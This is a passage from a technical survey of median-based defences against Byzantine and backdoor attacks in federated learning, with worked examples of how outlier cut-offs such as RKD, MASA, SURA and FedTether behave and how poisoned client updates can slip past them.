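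The 2019 paper also gives the dependence on dimension, which the simple formulas omit. The median's error from dishonest clients becomes $\alpha\sqrt d/\sqrt n$, while the corresponding term in the lower bound for any algorithm is still $\alpha/\sqrt n$. The two differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$, the same factor that separates the box from the ball.

### The price when every client is honest

The median uses the data less efficiently than the mean. For $K$ honest values from a distribution with density $f$ at its median, the variance of the sample median is approximately $1/(4Kf^2)$ when $K$ is large. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has $f = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so

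$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{median}) \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{K}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

The median's variance is about 1.57 times the mean's, so the median of 100 client values is about as precise as the mean of 64. With five clients, the ratio is 1.43.

The median's higher variance affects only the constants in the error rates above. It may explain part of the small loss of accuracy that Karimireddy and colleagues measured for the coordinate-wise median when all workers were honest and had similar data. The median has a higher variance than the mean for a normal distribution, but half the variance of the mean for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

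### How far a minority can move the median

The maximum shift is easy to calculate for a single parameter. Suppose that there are many clients, that a share $\varepsilon$ of them is dishonest, and that the honest values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The dishonest clients push hardest by all sending values above the median. The median $x$ must have half of all values below it, and only honest values lie there, so

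$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(x) = \frac12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The shift is 0.14 standard deviations for a dishonest share of 10%, 0.32 for 20% and 0.97 for 40%. For small shares it is about $1.25\varepsilon$. If each client has $n$ examples from the same distribution, the standard deviation is itself proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which gives Yin and colleagues' $\alpha/\sqrt n$.

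The shift grows quickly as the share $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, reaching 2.06 standard deviations at 49%. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that the median's error is of the best possible order up to a share of one fifth, and that the error grows with $\sqrt{\log(1/(1-2\varepsilon))}$ for larger shares.

These figures assume that the attacker cannot choose whose values it replaces. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) treats adding corrupt data and replacing honest data as separate cases. An attacker who could see all the honest values and take over the clients with the lowest ones would shift the median to $\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$, which is 0.25, 0.52 and 1.28 standard deviations for the same three shares. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives both limits for other distributions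 too. The earlier, lower figures are more realistic for federated learning, where an attacker usually controls the same few clients throughout.

The median looks much worse when the dishonest values are moderate. If 20% of clients all send 0.5, the mean moves by only $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The median moves by 0.32, as it would if they had sent a million, because it depends only on how many values lie on each side of it. If they send 0.2 instead, the median becomes 0.2, while the mean moves by 0.04.

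| Dishonest share | Largest median shift | Mean shift if all send 0.5 | Median shift if all send 0.5 | Value above which the mean shifts more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.59 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.42 |

The median is safer against values far from the honest mean, but the mean is safer against values within about one and a half standard deviations of it, or more when the dishonest share is large. Attackers already use values this close. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, which Bolatov and colleagues test, dishonest clients submit the honest mean of each parameter plus a fixed number of standard deviations. Bolatov and colleagues add one, and 15% of their clients are dishonest. Under the normal model with many clients, this would move the median by 0.22 standard deviations and the mean by 0.15.

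A shift inside the honest range can also ruin training. Xie and colleagues had six of 20 workers send the negative sum of all the correct gradients, multiplied by $10^{20}$. Training converged to bad solutions with both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. Under the normal model, having 30% of workers dishonest shifts the median of each parameter by 0.57 standard deviations, always against the direction of learning. Each gradient came from only 32 images, so the noise was probably large enough for that shift to outweigh the true gradient. Mean around median, which discards the values furthest from the median and averages the rest, performed as if there were no attack. This supports using the median as a reference point for discarding values instead of as the new model, at least when the attack is extreme.

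### Corruption spread across clients

So far, each client has been either entirely honest or entirely dishonest. Xie and colleagues also considered a more general threat, in which up to $q$ of the values for each parameter are corrupt, and the corrupt values may come from different clients for different parameters. They call a rule dimensionally Byzantine-resilient if its output still points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient and does not vary too much. The coordinate-wise median has this property when $q$ is less than half the number of clients and the honest gradients are not too noisy. The range proof applies to each parameter separately, so it does not matter which client sent which corrupt value.

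Xie and colleagues proved that no rule that returns one of its inputs can have this property. In their counterexample, described earlier, every client's vector has one corrupt parameter, a different one for each client. Whichever vector the server picks, its corrupt entry can be large enough to reverse the direction of the step. The medoid and Krum therefore lack the property. Averaging several whole models fails on the same counterexample, because every one of them is corrupt.

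In one test, Xie and colleagues flipped bits in one of the 20 values for each of the first 1,000 parameters. Only the coordinate-wise median and mean around median withstood it. Krum failed for every setting of its assumed number of attackers. In another test, the parameters were divided among 20 servers, and the attacker controlled one of them, multiplying each value arriving there by $-10^{20}$ with a probability of 0.05%. If 10,000 of a client's values pass through that server, the chance that none is corrupt is 0.7%. Breaking the median for a given parameter takes ten corrupt values out of 20, and the chance of that is about 2 in $10^{28}$.

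The theorem is a weaker objection to using whole-model selection against backdoors, because the server can still choose among the models of clients the attacker does not control.

### Parameter error and trigger behaviour

These guarantees all limit the distance between the server's result and some honest quantity, such as the honest range, the honest mean or the best model for clean data. But a backdoor defence is meant to keep the model's output correct when the trigger is present. A limit on distance would achieve this only if it were small compared with the parameter change that a backdoor needs.

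Taking the median of each weight can keep every weight within the honest range and still produce a model that responds to the trigger more strongly than a typical honest model does. Suppose a simple classifier's score for the target class is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the trigger adds 1 to each of 100 pixels. Honest clients' weights for these pixels vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. If 20% of clients are dishonest and all send high values for these weights, each median rises by $0.32\sigma$, well within the honest range. The trigger then adds $100 \times 0.32\sigma = 32\sigma$ to the score. In a single honest model, the random errors in the 100 weights partly cancel, so the trigger typically changes the score by only about $\sqrt{100}\,\sigma = 10\sigma$.

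If these pixels vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the shifted weights typically change the score of a clean image by only $3.2\sigma$, a tenth of the trigger's effect. This example is simplified, since real pixels are not independent and real networks are not weighted sums. But it shows that small shifts matter because the attacker can align a hundred or a million of them with the trigger, while the errors of honest clients point in all directions.

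Proofs for defences designed specifically against backdoors can have the same limitation. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) proves that its method, FedDAB, keeps the global update within a bounded distance of the average honest update. The bound is useful evidence of robustness, but it again applies to parameters and not to attack success.

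In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) base a theory of backdoors on $\delta$, the distance between the average honest update and the average backdoored one. They argue that robust aggregation and outlier detection work better as $\delta$ grows, and conclude that every such defence that lets the model learn at all has some $\delta$ below which a backdoored update gets through. Their argument is informal, but they also tested it using attackers who knew the defence and the honest updates. These attacks broke 13 existing defences, including Krum, with at most four dishonest clients out of 20 and in some cases only one.

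## Selecting whole models by their distance from the median

A server can use the median as a reference point instead of adopting it as the new global model. It discards the client models far from the median and combines the rest. The global model is then built from complete client models, and the server never sends the median to the clients.

### The selection step

In each round, the server does the following:

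1. Compute the median $m$ of the client models, usually one parameter at a time.
2. Measure the distance $d_i$ of each client model from $m$.
3. Set a cut-off $\epsilon$.
4. Keep the clients with $d_i \le \epsilon$.
5. Combine the kept models, usually by averaging them.

Published methods differ mainly in what they measure and where they put the cut-off. Robust Knowledge Distillation (RKD), from Alharbi and colleagues, applies the selection step to a cluster of client models that an earlier stage has classified as benign. It adds up the absolute differences over all parameters, which gives the $L_1$ or Manhattan distance:

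$$d_i = \lVert \theta_i - m \rVert_1 = \sum_j |\theta_{i,j} - m_j|, \qquad \epsilon = \mu_d + k\,\sigma_d$$

Here $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances, and $k$ sets how strict the cut-off is. Alharbi and colleagues offer this cut-off as an example of what "one may set" and do not give a value for $k$, although the choice matters a great deal.

### How an outlier can raise its own cut-off

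In the five-client example, the coordinate-wise median is (1.1, 2.0). The $L_1$ distances from it are 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.5 for C, 0.1 for D and 15.9 for E, the poisoned model. Their mean is 3.38 and their standard deviation is 6.26.

With $k=1$, the cut-off is 9.64. The server drops E and averages the other four, which gives the honest mean, (1.025, 2.025). With $k=2$, the cut-off is 15.904, so E passes by 0.004. The server then averages all five models and gets (2.62, 0.42), the same result as federated averaging.

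Moving E further away would not change this, because E's distance raises both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose that one of $n$ distances lies $u$ above the mean. The other $n-1$ must then lie a total of $u$ below it, and their squared deviations add up to at least $u^2/(n-1)$. Therefore

$$n\sigma_d^2 \;\ge\; u^2 + \frac{u^2}{n-1} = \frac{n\,u^2}{n-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u \le \sigma_d\sqrt{n-1}$$

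With five clients, no distance can exceed the mean by more than two standard deviations, so a server using $k=2$ can never drop a client. With 30 clients the limit is 5.4, so a single outlier is easier to remove. Some software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the standard deviation, which lowers the five-client limit to 1.79.

Several poisoned models are harder to remove than one because the cut-off can exclude only a limited share of the models. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, fewer than $1/(1+k^2)$ of the distances can lie above $\mu_d + k\sigma_d$, which is less than half for $k=1$, a fifth for $k=2$ and a tenth for $k=3$. If a fifth of the models in RKD's cluster were poisoned, a cut-off with $k=2$ could not remove all of them. The median step therefore depends on the clustering to leave few poisoned models in the cluster.

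One extreme model can also keep another from being dropped. Suppose the sixth client F from the earlier example joins and sends (2.62, 0.42). The median becomes (1.15, 1.9), F's distance is 2.95 and E's is 15.75. The cut-off for $k=1$ is 8.97, so the server drops E but keeps F, although F is more than four times as far from the median as any honest model.

### Median absolute deviation

A more robust cut-off replaces the mean and standard deviation of the distances with medians. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of a set of values from their own median:

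$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i\bigl(|d_i - \operatorname{median}(d)|\bigr)$$

For normally distributed values, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. A server can then drop any client whose distance exceeds the median distance by more than, say, three times this scaled MAD.

The median distance in the five-client example is 0.3. The five distances differ from it by 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 15.6, so the MAD is 0.2 and the unit is 0.297. The cut-off is $0.3 + 3 \times 0.297 = 1.19$, so the server drops E. The result would be the same if E were a million times further away. If F is added to the example, the cut-off is 1.56 and the server drops both attackers.

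Some studies use a cut-off of two units. About 95% of normally distributed values score below 2, so about one in 22 scores higher even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) uses this cut-off to remove suspicious labels from training data. It justifies the choice by claiming that a value above 2 has over a 95% probability of being an outlier, which confuses that probability with the share of ordinary values below 2.

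The MAD also fails when more than half the distances are identical, because it is then zero and any other distance is infinitely many MADs from the median. A very small MAD causes nearly the same problem and can easily arise by chance when there are few clients.

### Reducing weights gradually

Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, deals with small MADs by setting a minimum for the unit. The method works on client updates and replaces the all-or-nothing cut-off with a weight. The server computes each update's squared Euclidean distance $e_i$ from the coordinate-wise median and converts it into a score:

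$$z_i = \frac{e_i - \operatorname{median}(e)}{s}, \qquad s = \max\bigl(1.4826\,\text{MAD}(e),\; 0.5\,\operatorname{median}(e)\bigr)$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid division by zero.) The server then multiplies each client's usual weight, its number of training examples, by

$$\gamma_i = \exp\bigl(-2\max(0,\, z_i - 3)\bigr)$$

Every client with a score of 3 or less keeps its full weight. A score of 3.5 reduces the weight to 37%, a score of 4 to 14% and a score of 5 to 2%. If no client scores above 3, the result is identical to that of federated averaging, so the defence has no effect on accuracy in that round.

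In the example, the squared distances are 0.01, 0.05, 0.13, 0.01 and 126.41. The unit is 0.059, so C's score is 1.35 and E's is about 2,130. E's weight is effectively zero, and the server again obtains the honest mean if the clients' datasets are the same size.

Al-Masri tested FedTether against random noise, reversed updates and the "A Little Is Enough" attack, which were all meant to ruin accuracy, not plant a backdoor. The attackers did not adapt to the defence or coordinate with one another. Al-Masri argues that an attacker that stays below the threshold can do only limited harm, because its update is no further from the median than an unusual honest client's. However, the threshold limits the size of the update but not its direction, which a backdoor depends on.

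### A cut-off based on the median's own length

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks*, do not use the spread of the distances at all. Their method, InferGuard, keeps client $i$ if

$$\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_{\text{med}} \rVert_2 \le \lambda\, \lVert \Delta_{\text{med}} \rVert_2$$

where $\Delta_{\text{med}}$ is the coordinate-wise median of the updates. The server averages the updates that pass. If none does, it uses the one closest to the median.

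An attacker who sends a more extreme update cannot raise this cut-off much, because the median hardly moves. But the cut-off depends on how far the global model is from the median of the client models. If the global model in the example starts the round at (0, 0), the median update has a length of 2.28. With $\lambda=2$ the cut-off is 4.56, and the server drops only E, whose Euclidean distance is 11.24. If the client models are the same but the global model starts at (1.0, 1.9), close to where the honest clients end up, the median update has a length of only 0.14. The cut-off falls to 0.28, and the server also drops C, an honest client at a distance of 0.36.

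This could become a problem late in training, when honest clients' updates no longer share a clear direction but still differ because the clients have different data. In the extreme case, honest updates are independent normal noise around zero. With many parameters, each update's distance from the median would then be about 2.6 times the median's length for ten clients and about 8 times for 100. A server with $\lambda=2$ would reject nearly every honest client in both cases. Because this ratio grows with the number of clients, a value of $\lambda$ that works for a small group may not work for a large one.

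Xu and colleagues had to choose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset, from 1.2 for traffic signs to 3.0 for photographed house numbers. They designed InferGuard against a different attack, in which a dishonest client tries to reconstruct other clients' training images. With one attacker among ten clients on MNIST, InferGuard never selected the attacker's update after the attack began, while Multi-Krum selected it in almost every round. This shows that the rule can identify a deviating client, but the experiment did not involve a backdoor.

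### Scoring behaviour instead of parameters

A server can also apply a median-based cut-off to the behaviour of client models. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) introduced one such method, MASA, in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*. The server trains each client model to misclassify a small set of clean, labelled images and adds up the model's losses during this training. Backdoored models accumulate larger losses than benign ones. The paper's explanation is that parameters serving the backdoor are mostly inactive on clean images, so this reverse training acts mainly on the remaining parameters and damages them faster.

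Before the reverse training, the server mixes each client's update with the average update, so that honest clients with different data behave more alike. It then gives each total loss $A_i$ a score:

$$c_i = \frac{A_i - \operatorname{median}(A)}{\sigma_A}$$

The server keeps the clients with $c_i < 1.0$ and averages their original updates. Only unusually large losses count as suspicious. MASA takes the median of a single number per client, so it never computes a median model.

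The score uses the median as its centre but still divides by the standard deviation, which the attackers can increase. In the main experiments, four of 20 clients were malicious. If all honest clients had the same loss and all malicious clients shared a larger one, each malicious client would score exactly 2.5, however large the gap. Differences among the honest clients would usually lower this score.

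That ceiling may explain why MASA is so sensitive to its threshold. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, averaged over three attacks, a threshold of 1.0 let through 6.8% of malicious models and 98.5% of honest ones. Raising the threshold to 1.5 let through 71.7% of malicious models, and raising it to 2.0 let through 95.3%. Lowering it to 0.5 let through 4.5% of malicious models but only 88.8% of honest ones.

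The standard deviation also makes the threshold depend on whether there is an attack. Malicious clients raise the standard deviation, which lowers honest clients' scores. Without attackers, a threshold of 1.0 would reject about 16% of honest clients in every round if their losses were normally distributed.

In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) replaced the standard deviation with 1.4826 times the MAD. Their method, SURA, uses the standard deviation only when the MAD is zero. They set the threshold at 2.03 so that about 2% of honest clients would exceed it in trial runs without attackers.

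SURA needs far fewer clean images than MASA. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the average success rate of six attacks against MASA was 0.35% when the server had 500 images but 80.1% when it had ten. With ten images, SURA's average was 0.53%. The MAD is probably not the main reason for the improvement, since SURA also changes how the server carries out the reverse training and measures the loss. In a separate comparison at equal false-alarm rates, changing only how the loss was measured reduced attack success from 81.7% to 0.8%.

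The calibrated threshold did not transfer perfectly. When Kim and colleagues applied SURA with the same settings to a different network and to CIFAR-10, average attack success was 26.1%. That was still lower than MASA's 48.7% with 500 images.

The table summarises the rules. The last column follows from the formulas.

| Method | What the server measures | Which clients it keeps | Minimum kept |
|---|---|---|---|
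| RKD | $L_1$ distance from the median model | Distance up to mean + $k$ standard deviations | More than half if $k \ge 1$ |
| InferGuard | Euclidean distance from the median update | Distance up to $\lambda$ times the median's length | One |
| MASA | Total loss during reverse training | Less than 1.0 standard deviations above the median | Half |
| SURA | Rise in loss after reverse training | Up to 2.03 MAD units above the median | Half |
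| FedTether | Squared Euclidean distance from the median update | Full weight up to 3 units above the median | Half at full weight |

A rule that always keeps at least half of the clients cannot exclude a malicious majority. RKD's tests include cases where 60% of clients are malicious, so its clustering has to remove most of them before the median step.

### Distances in millions of dimensions

A distance compresses millions of parameter differences into one number, and a backdoor may have little effect on that number. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, argue that Euclidean distance becomes meaningless for vectors this long. They cite a theorem by Beyer and colleagues about the nearest and furthest of a set of random points. If the relative spread of the distances shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, then

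$$\frac{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}{D_{\min}} \to 0$$

and all the points end up about equally far away. Huang and colleagues recommend the $L_1$ distance instead, because the gap $D_{\max} - D_{\min}$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ for $L_1$ but stays roughly constant for Euclidean distance.

This is a weak argument for $L_1$, because $L_1$ distances are also larger overall. They grow in proportion to $d$ and Euclidean distances in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so the relative gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for both. For a million independent, normally distributed differences, the standard deviation of the distance is 0.08% of its mean for $L_1$ and 0.07% for Euclidean distance. A cut-off measured in standard deviations or MADs also removes the difference in scale.

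The two distances respond differently to changes in a few parameters. Suppose that each of a million parameters in an honest model differs from the median by an independent normal amount with standard deviation 1. To raise the squared Euclidean distance by three of its standard deviations, an attacker who changes a single parameter must shift it by about 65. To raise the $L_1$ distance by three of its standard deviations, the attacker must shift the parameter by about 1,800. If the attacker shifts every parameter equally, just under 0.07 is enough for either distance.

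High dimensions therefore help a server detect small changes spread over the whole model, but make changes to a few parameters easy to hide. If a backdoor shifts 100 of the million parameters by 3 each, the squared Euclidean distance rises by 0.6 standard deviations and the $L_1$ distance by 0.4, so neither change would stand out. Real clients are even harder to tell apart, because their distances also vary with the amount and kind of data they hold.

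An attacker can do better by copying the honest average for all the other parameters. *Cronus* (2019) describes this attack on Krum, which also compares whole vectors. In the same model with a million parameters, an honest client's Euclidean distance from the median is about 1,000. An attacker who matches the median everywhere else can therefore shift one parameter by 1,000 and be no further from the median than an honest client. With $L_1$ distance, the attacker could shift it by about 800,000.

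Large layers also dominate the $L_1$ distance. The ResNet-18 that Alharbi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 11.2 million parameters. Roughly three quarters are in its last group of convolutional layers, and only 5,130 are in the final layer, which turns features into class scores. If all parameters differ by similar amounts, the final layer contributes about 0.05% of the distance, so an attacker could double the differences in that layer and barely change the total.

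One remedy is to compare layers separately. In *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) measure the length of each layer's update and the balance of positive and negative signs in it, then score both measures by their distance from the median in standard deviations. Because the scores have no units, one threshold per measure works for all layers. The server may keep a client's update for one layer and discard it for another, so the new global model no longer consists of whole client models.

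*FedSurrogate* (2026) compares clients only on the layers where their updates disagree most in direction. It uses the angle between updates because their lengths vary with how much data each client has. FedDAB, from *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, adds a check on individual parameters. For each client, the server takes the 30% of parameters that the client changed most and measures how often their signs match the majority's. This targets attackers who flip or enlarge a few parameters without noticeably changing the whole update's length or direction.

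Huang and colleagues combine $L_1$ distance, Euclidean distance and angle into one score, because angle alone does not reveal that an update has been enlarged and length alone does not reveal that it points the wrong way. In the CIFAR-100 test by Kim and colleagues, where clients held very uneven data, average attack success against this method was still 94.5%, compared with 99.3% for plain averaging.

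### What a model can do once it passes

A client model that passes the cut-off usually enters the average at full weight, with every parameter unchanged. The coordinate-wise median has no cut-off and limits each client's influence on every parameter.

Suppose that E sends (1.6, 1.5) instead of (9.0, −6.0). Its $L_1$ distance from the median is now 1.0, which is below the MAD cut-off of 1.19. The server keeps all five models and averages them to get (1.14, 1.92), which is 0.16 from the honest mean. The coordinate-wise median is still (1.1, 2.0), which is 0.08 from the honest mean.

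The difference can be far larger for a single parameter. If the attacker with the shift of 1,000 is one of 20 clients and passes selection, averaging moves that parameter by 50 honest standard deviations. Under the normal model used earlier, the same attacker could move the median by only about 0.07 standard deviations. But a moderate shift moves the average less than the median, so selection works best with a tight cut-off on every parameter as well as on the total distance.

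Bulyan combines both kinds of protection. According to *FedGraM* (2025), the server first uses a rule such as Krum to select $K-2f$ whole updates, where $f$ is the assumed number of attackers. It then applies mean around median to those updates, averaging $K-4f$ values per parameter. With 20 clients and four assumed attackers, the server selects 12 updates and averages four values per parameter. The second step would remove the shift of 1,000, but it discards most of what the clients sent.

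A simpler precaution is to limit the length of the kept updates. FedDAB shortens any update longer than the median length of those it has kept, and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) does the same. Both methods select mainly by direction, so without this limit an enlarged update could pass at full size. If E passes with its original model and the round started at (0, 0), the limit changes the average from (2.62, 0.42) to (1.21, 1.36). E still pulls the average in its own direction, but the error falls from 2.26 to 0.69.

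Stronger assumptions make it possible to prove a limit on the harm from models that pass. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume that most machines are honest and that every honest gradient lies within a known distance $V$ of the true gradient. Any two honest gradients then lie within $2V$ of each other. The server picks as its reference point any submitted gradient that lies within $2V$ of more than half of all gradients. At least one gradient in that majority is honest, so the reference point is at most $3V$ from the true gradient.

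The server keeps the gradients within $4V$ of the reference point. Every honest gradient passes, because it is within $V$ of the true gradient, which is within $3V$ of the reference point. A dishonest gradient that passes is at most $4V + 3V = 7V$ from the true gradient. If a share $\alpha$ of the machines is dishonest, together they add an error of at most $7\alpha V$ to the average in a single round.

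An attacker could still push slightly in the same direction every round, much as repeated updates of ordinary size planted a backdoor in Dao and colleagues' tests. Alistarh and colleagues therefore also compare each machine's running total of gradients with a median of the running totals. Over $T$ rounds, honest random errors partly cancel, so their total grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, while the total of a constant push grows as $T$ and eventually crosses the threshold. The proof requires a convex loss, honest machines with the same data distribution, and every machine taking part in every round. A phone network that picks a few clients at random each round would not meet the last condition, and honest clients with different data would also accumulate constant differences.

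## Robust Knowledge Distillation: clustering, median selection and distillation together

Median-based selection needs a set of models that is mostly honest. In Robust Knowledge Distillation (RKD), Alharbi and colleagues try to obtain such a set by clustering the clients first, and they follow the selection with extra training on the server. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Score each client model by its similarity to the current global model.
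2. Cluster the scores and keep the cluster with the highest average.
3. Take the coordinate-wise median of the models in that cluster and keep those near it.
4. Average the kept models, then train the average to imitate them on unlabelled images.

Alharbi and colleagues intend the clustering to catch updates with an unusual direction, the median selection to catch updates with an unusual size, and the final training to counter subtle deviations that show up in neither direction nor size. Their results only partly match these intended roles.

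### Similarity to the global model

The score is the cosine similarity between the client model and the global model:

$$s_i = \frac{\theta_i \cdot \theta^t}{\lVert\theta_i\rVert\,\lVert\theta^t\rVert}$$

The score equals 1 when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. In the five-client example, if the global model starts the round at (1.0, 1.9), the scores are 1.000 for D, 0.9998 for A, 0.995 for B, 0.991 for C and −0.10 for E, the poisoned model. This reduces each model to a single number, so clustering takes little computation however large the network is.

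Alharbi and colleagues describe a scaling attack that multiplies a whole model by a constant. This does not change the model's score, because the cosine does not depend on length. If E sent (10, 19), ten times the global model, it would score exactly 1.

The score is also a weak test of an update's direction, because it compares whole models, and a client model consists mostly of the global model it started from. Suppose that an update has a component of length $a$ along the global model and a component of length $b$ at right angles to it. Then

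$$s = \frac{\lVert\theta^t\rVert + a}{\sqrt{(\lVert\theta^t\rVert + a)^2 + b^2}}$$

Two updates with the same $a$ and $b$ get the same score, even if their perpendicular components point in opposite directions. With millions of parameters, nearly all of a typical update is probably perpendicular to the global model, so the score mainly measures how far the client moved. If the global model has length 100, a perpendicular update scores 0.9988 if its length is 5 and 0.9998 if its length is 2.

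The server keeps the cluster with the highest average score, so it tends to favour the clients that changed the model least. This excludes attackers who enlarge their updates. It would also exclude honest clients with unusual data if they had to change the model more than the others, and an attacker could exploit it by sending smaller updates than the honest clients do. Once the global model contains a backdoor, attackers need to change it less, which would also raise their scores.

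### Clustering with HDBSCAN

The server groups the scores with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. One way to picture it is to link every pair of scores closer together than some distance, then gradually shrink that distance so that groups break apart as links disappear. HDBSCAN treats any fragment with fewer than $Q$ members as noise and keeps the groups that hold together over a wide range of distances.

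The more familiar K-means algorithm requires the number of clusters in advance. In tests of an earlier defence, described in Alharbi's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, this was set to five more than the number of attackers, but a real server would not know how many attackers there were. HDBSCAN gave lower error in those tests, but its settings also depended on the number of attackers. The minimum cluster size was 18 to 24 for fewer than 12 attackers among 30 clients, and 9 to 12 for 15 or 18 attackers.

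RKD replaces this tuning with a formula, where $N$ is the number of clients and $r$ the round, counted from zero:

$$Q = \max\bigl(2,\ \lceil 0.2N - r\rceil\bigr)$$

Alharbi explains that honest models vary a lot early in training, so a large $Q$ keeps their cluster from breaking up. Honest models become more alike as training goes on, and a smaller $Q$ then helps isolate small groups of attackers.

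For 30 clients, the formula sets $Q$ to 6, 5, 4 and 3 in the first four rounds and to 2 in every later round. Alharbi and colleagues compared it with fixed values on CIFAR-10, with 40% of clients running the adaptive-trigger attack, A3FL. Attack success was high when $Q$ was fixed at 2 and low with the formula. These two settings differ only in the first four rounds, so those rounds must matter a great deal.

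Fixing $Q$ at 20 also raised attack success. This was a poor setting to test, because only 18 of the 30 clients were honest, so any cluster of 20 had to include at least two attackers.

A minimum of 2 also allows the server to keep very few clients. In the five-client example, HDBSCAN could split the honest clients into one cluster with A and D and another with B and C. The server would keep only A and D. Their average, (1.05, 2.05), is close to the honest mean, but the server would lose everything B and C learned in that round.

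### Median selection inside the cluster

The server then keeps the models whose $L_1$ distance from the cluster's median is at most the mean distance plus $k$ standard deviations. This can remove the scaled model that cannot be detected from the cosine. If E sends (10, 19) and joins A and D in a cluster, the median is (1.1, 2.1), and the distances are 0.2 for A, 0 for D and 25.8 for E. The cut-off is 20.8 with $k=1$, so the server drops E, but it rises to 32.9 with $k=2$, so the server keeps E.

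Median selection has no effect in a cluster of two models. The median is their midpoint, so both models are equally far from it and both pass.

*SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026), a later defence from some of the same researchers, shows how much $k$ can matter. It scored client models by the uncertainty of their predictions and tried cut-offs at the median score plus or minus $k$ standard deviations. With 40% of clients malicious and α = 0.5, it caught 45% of the malicious clients at $k$ = 1.5 and 67% at $k$ = 0.5. These rates do not carry over to RKD, which measures something else, but they suggest that the RKD paper's failure to report $k$ matters.

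### Distillation

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more other models, the teachers. In RKD, the teachers are the selected client models, and the student starts as their average. The server needs images but no labels, because the teachers' outputs serve as the targets.

For each image $x$, the server averages the teachers' logits, which are the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities. It then divides by a temperature $T$ and applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities:

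$$\tilde y(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal E}\frac{f_i(x)}{T}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the set of selected clients and $f_i(x)$ is the vector of logits from client $i$'s model. If the average logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at $T=1$, and 51%, 31% and 19% at $T=4$. The higher temperature gives the student more information about the teachers' relative scores for the wrong classes.

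The student learns by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from these targets. The server keeps a running average of the student's parameters during training and uses it as the new global model.

It is not clear why this would remove a backdoor. The server's images contain no triggers, so the student does not learn the trigger from the targets. But the student starts from an average of the client models, so if one of them is poisoned, the student already contains part of its backdoor. According to the explanation behind MASA, the parameters that serve a backdoor are mostly inactive on clean images, so training on clean images may barely change them.

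Averaging logits also reintroduces the mean's sensitivity to outliers. Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) point out in *FedRAD* that logits have no upper limit, so a single attacker can shift their average a long way. RKD relies on its earlier steps to exclude the attacker's model.

### Withholding the new model from rejected clients

RKD does not send the new global model to clients it has classified as malicious. These clients continue from their own local models until the server reclassifies them. This deprives an adaptive attacker of the information it needs to adjust its trigger.

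Early classifications may also be hard to reverse, because a rejected client keeps training alone and drifts away from the global model. This drift lowers its cosine similarity and makes another rejection more likely, which would help explain why the value of $Q$ in the first four rounds has such a lasting effect. An honest client that the server rejects by mistake would face the same problem.

Alharbi and colleagues also tested a version that sends rejected clients the new global model with a little noise added, so that these clients cannot tell they were rejected. The noise vector has a length of about 0.0001. This changes each of the 11.2 million parameters of a ResNet-18 by typically 0.00000003, so an attacker effectively receives the real model. Accuracy was nearly identical, and they report that this version also limited adaptive attacks. If so, the defence does not depend on withholding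 the model.

### The tests

All the experiments used 30 clients, of which 6, 12 or 18 were malicious. Each malicious client added the trigger to half of its training data. The datasets were CIFAR-10, EMNIST (about 814,000 handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes). Alharbi and colleagues repeated every experiment five times.

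Four of the attacks are the distributed-trigger, adaptive-trigger, parameter-flipping and scaling attacks introduced earlier. The fifth, the anti-distillation backdoor attack (ADBA), comes from centralised training, where it plants a backdoor that survives distillation from a teacher model into a student. Alharbi and colleagues adapted it by treating the global model as the teacher and the client models as the students. RKD distils in the opposite direction, from the client models to the global model, so ADBA may be an easier test than its name implies.

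| Attack | Datasets | α |
|---|---|---|
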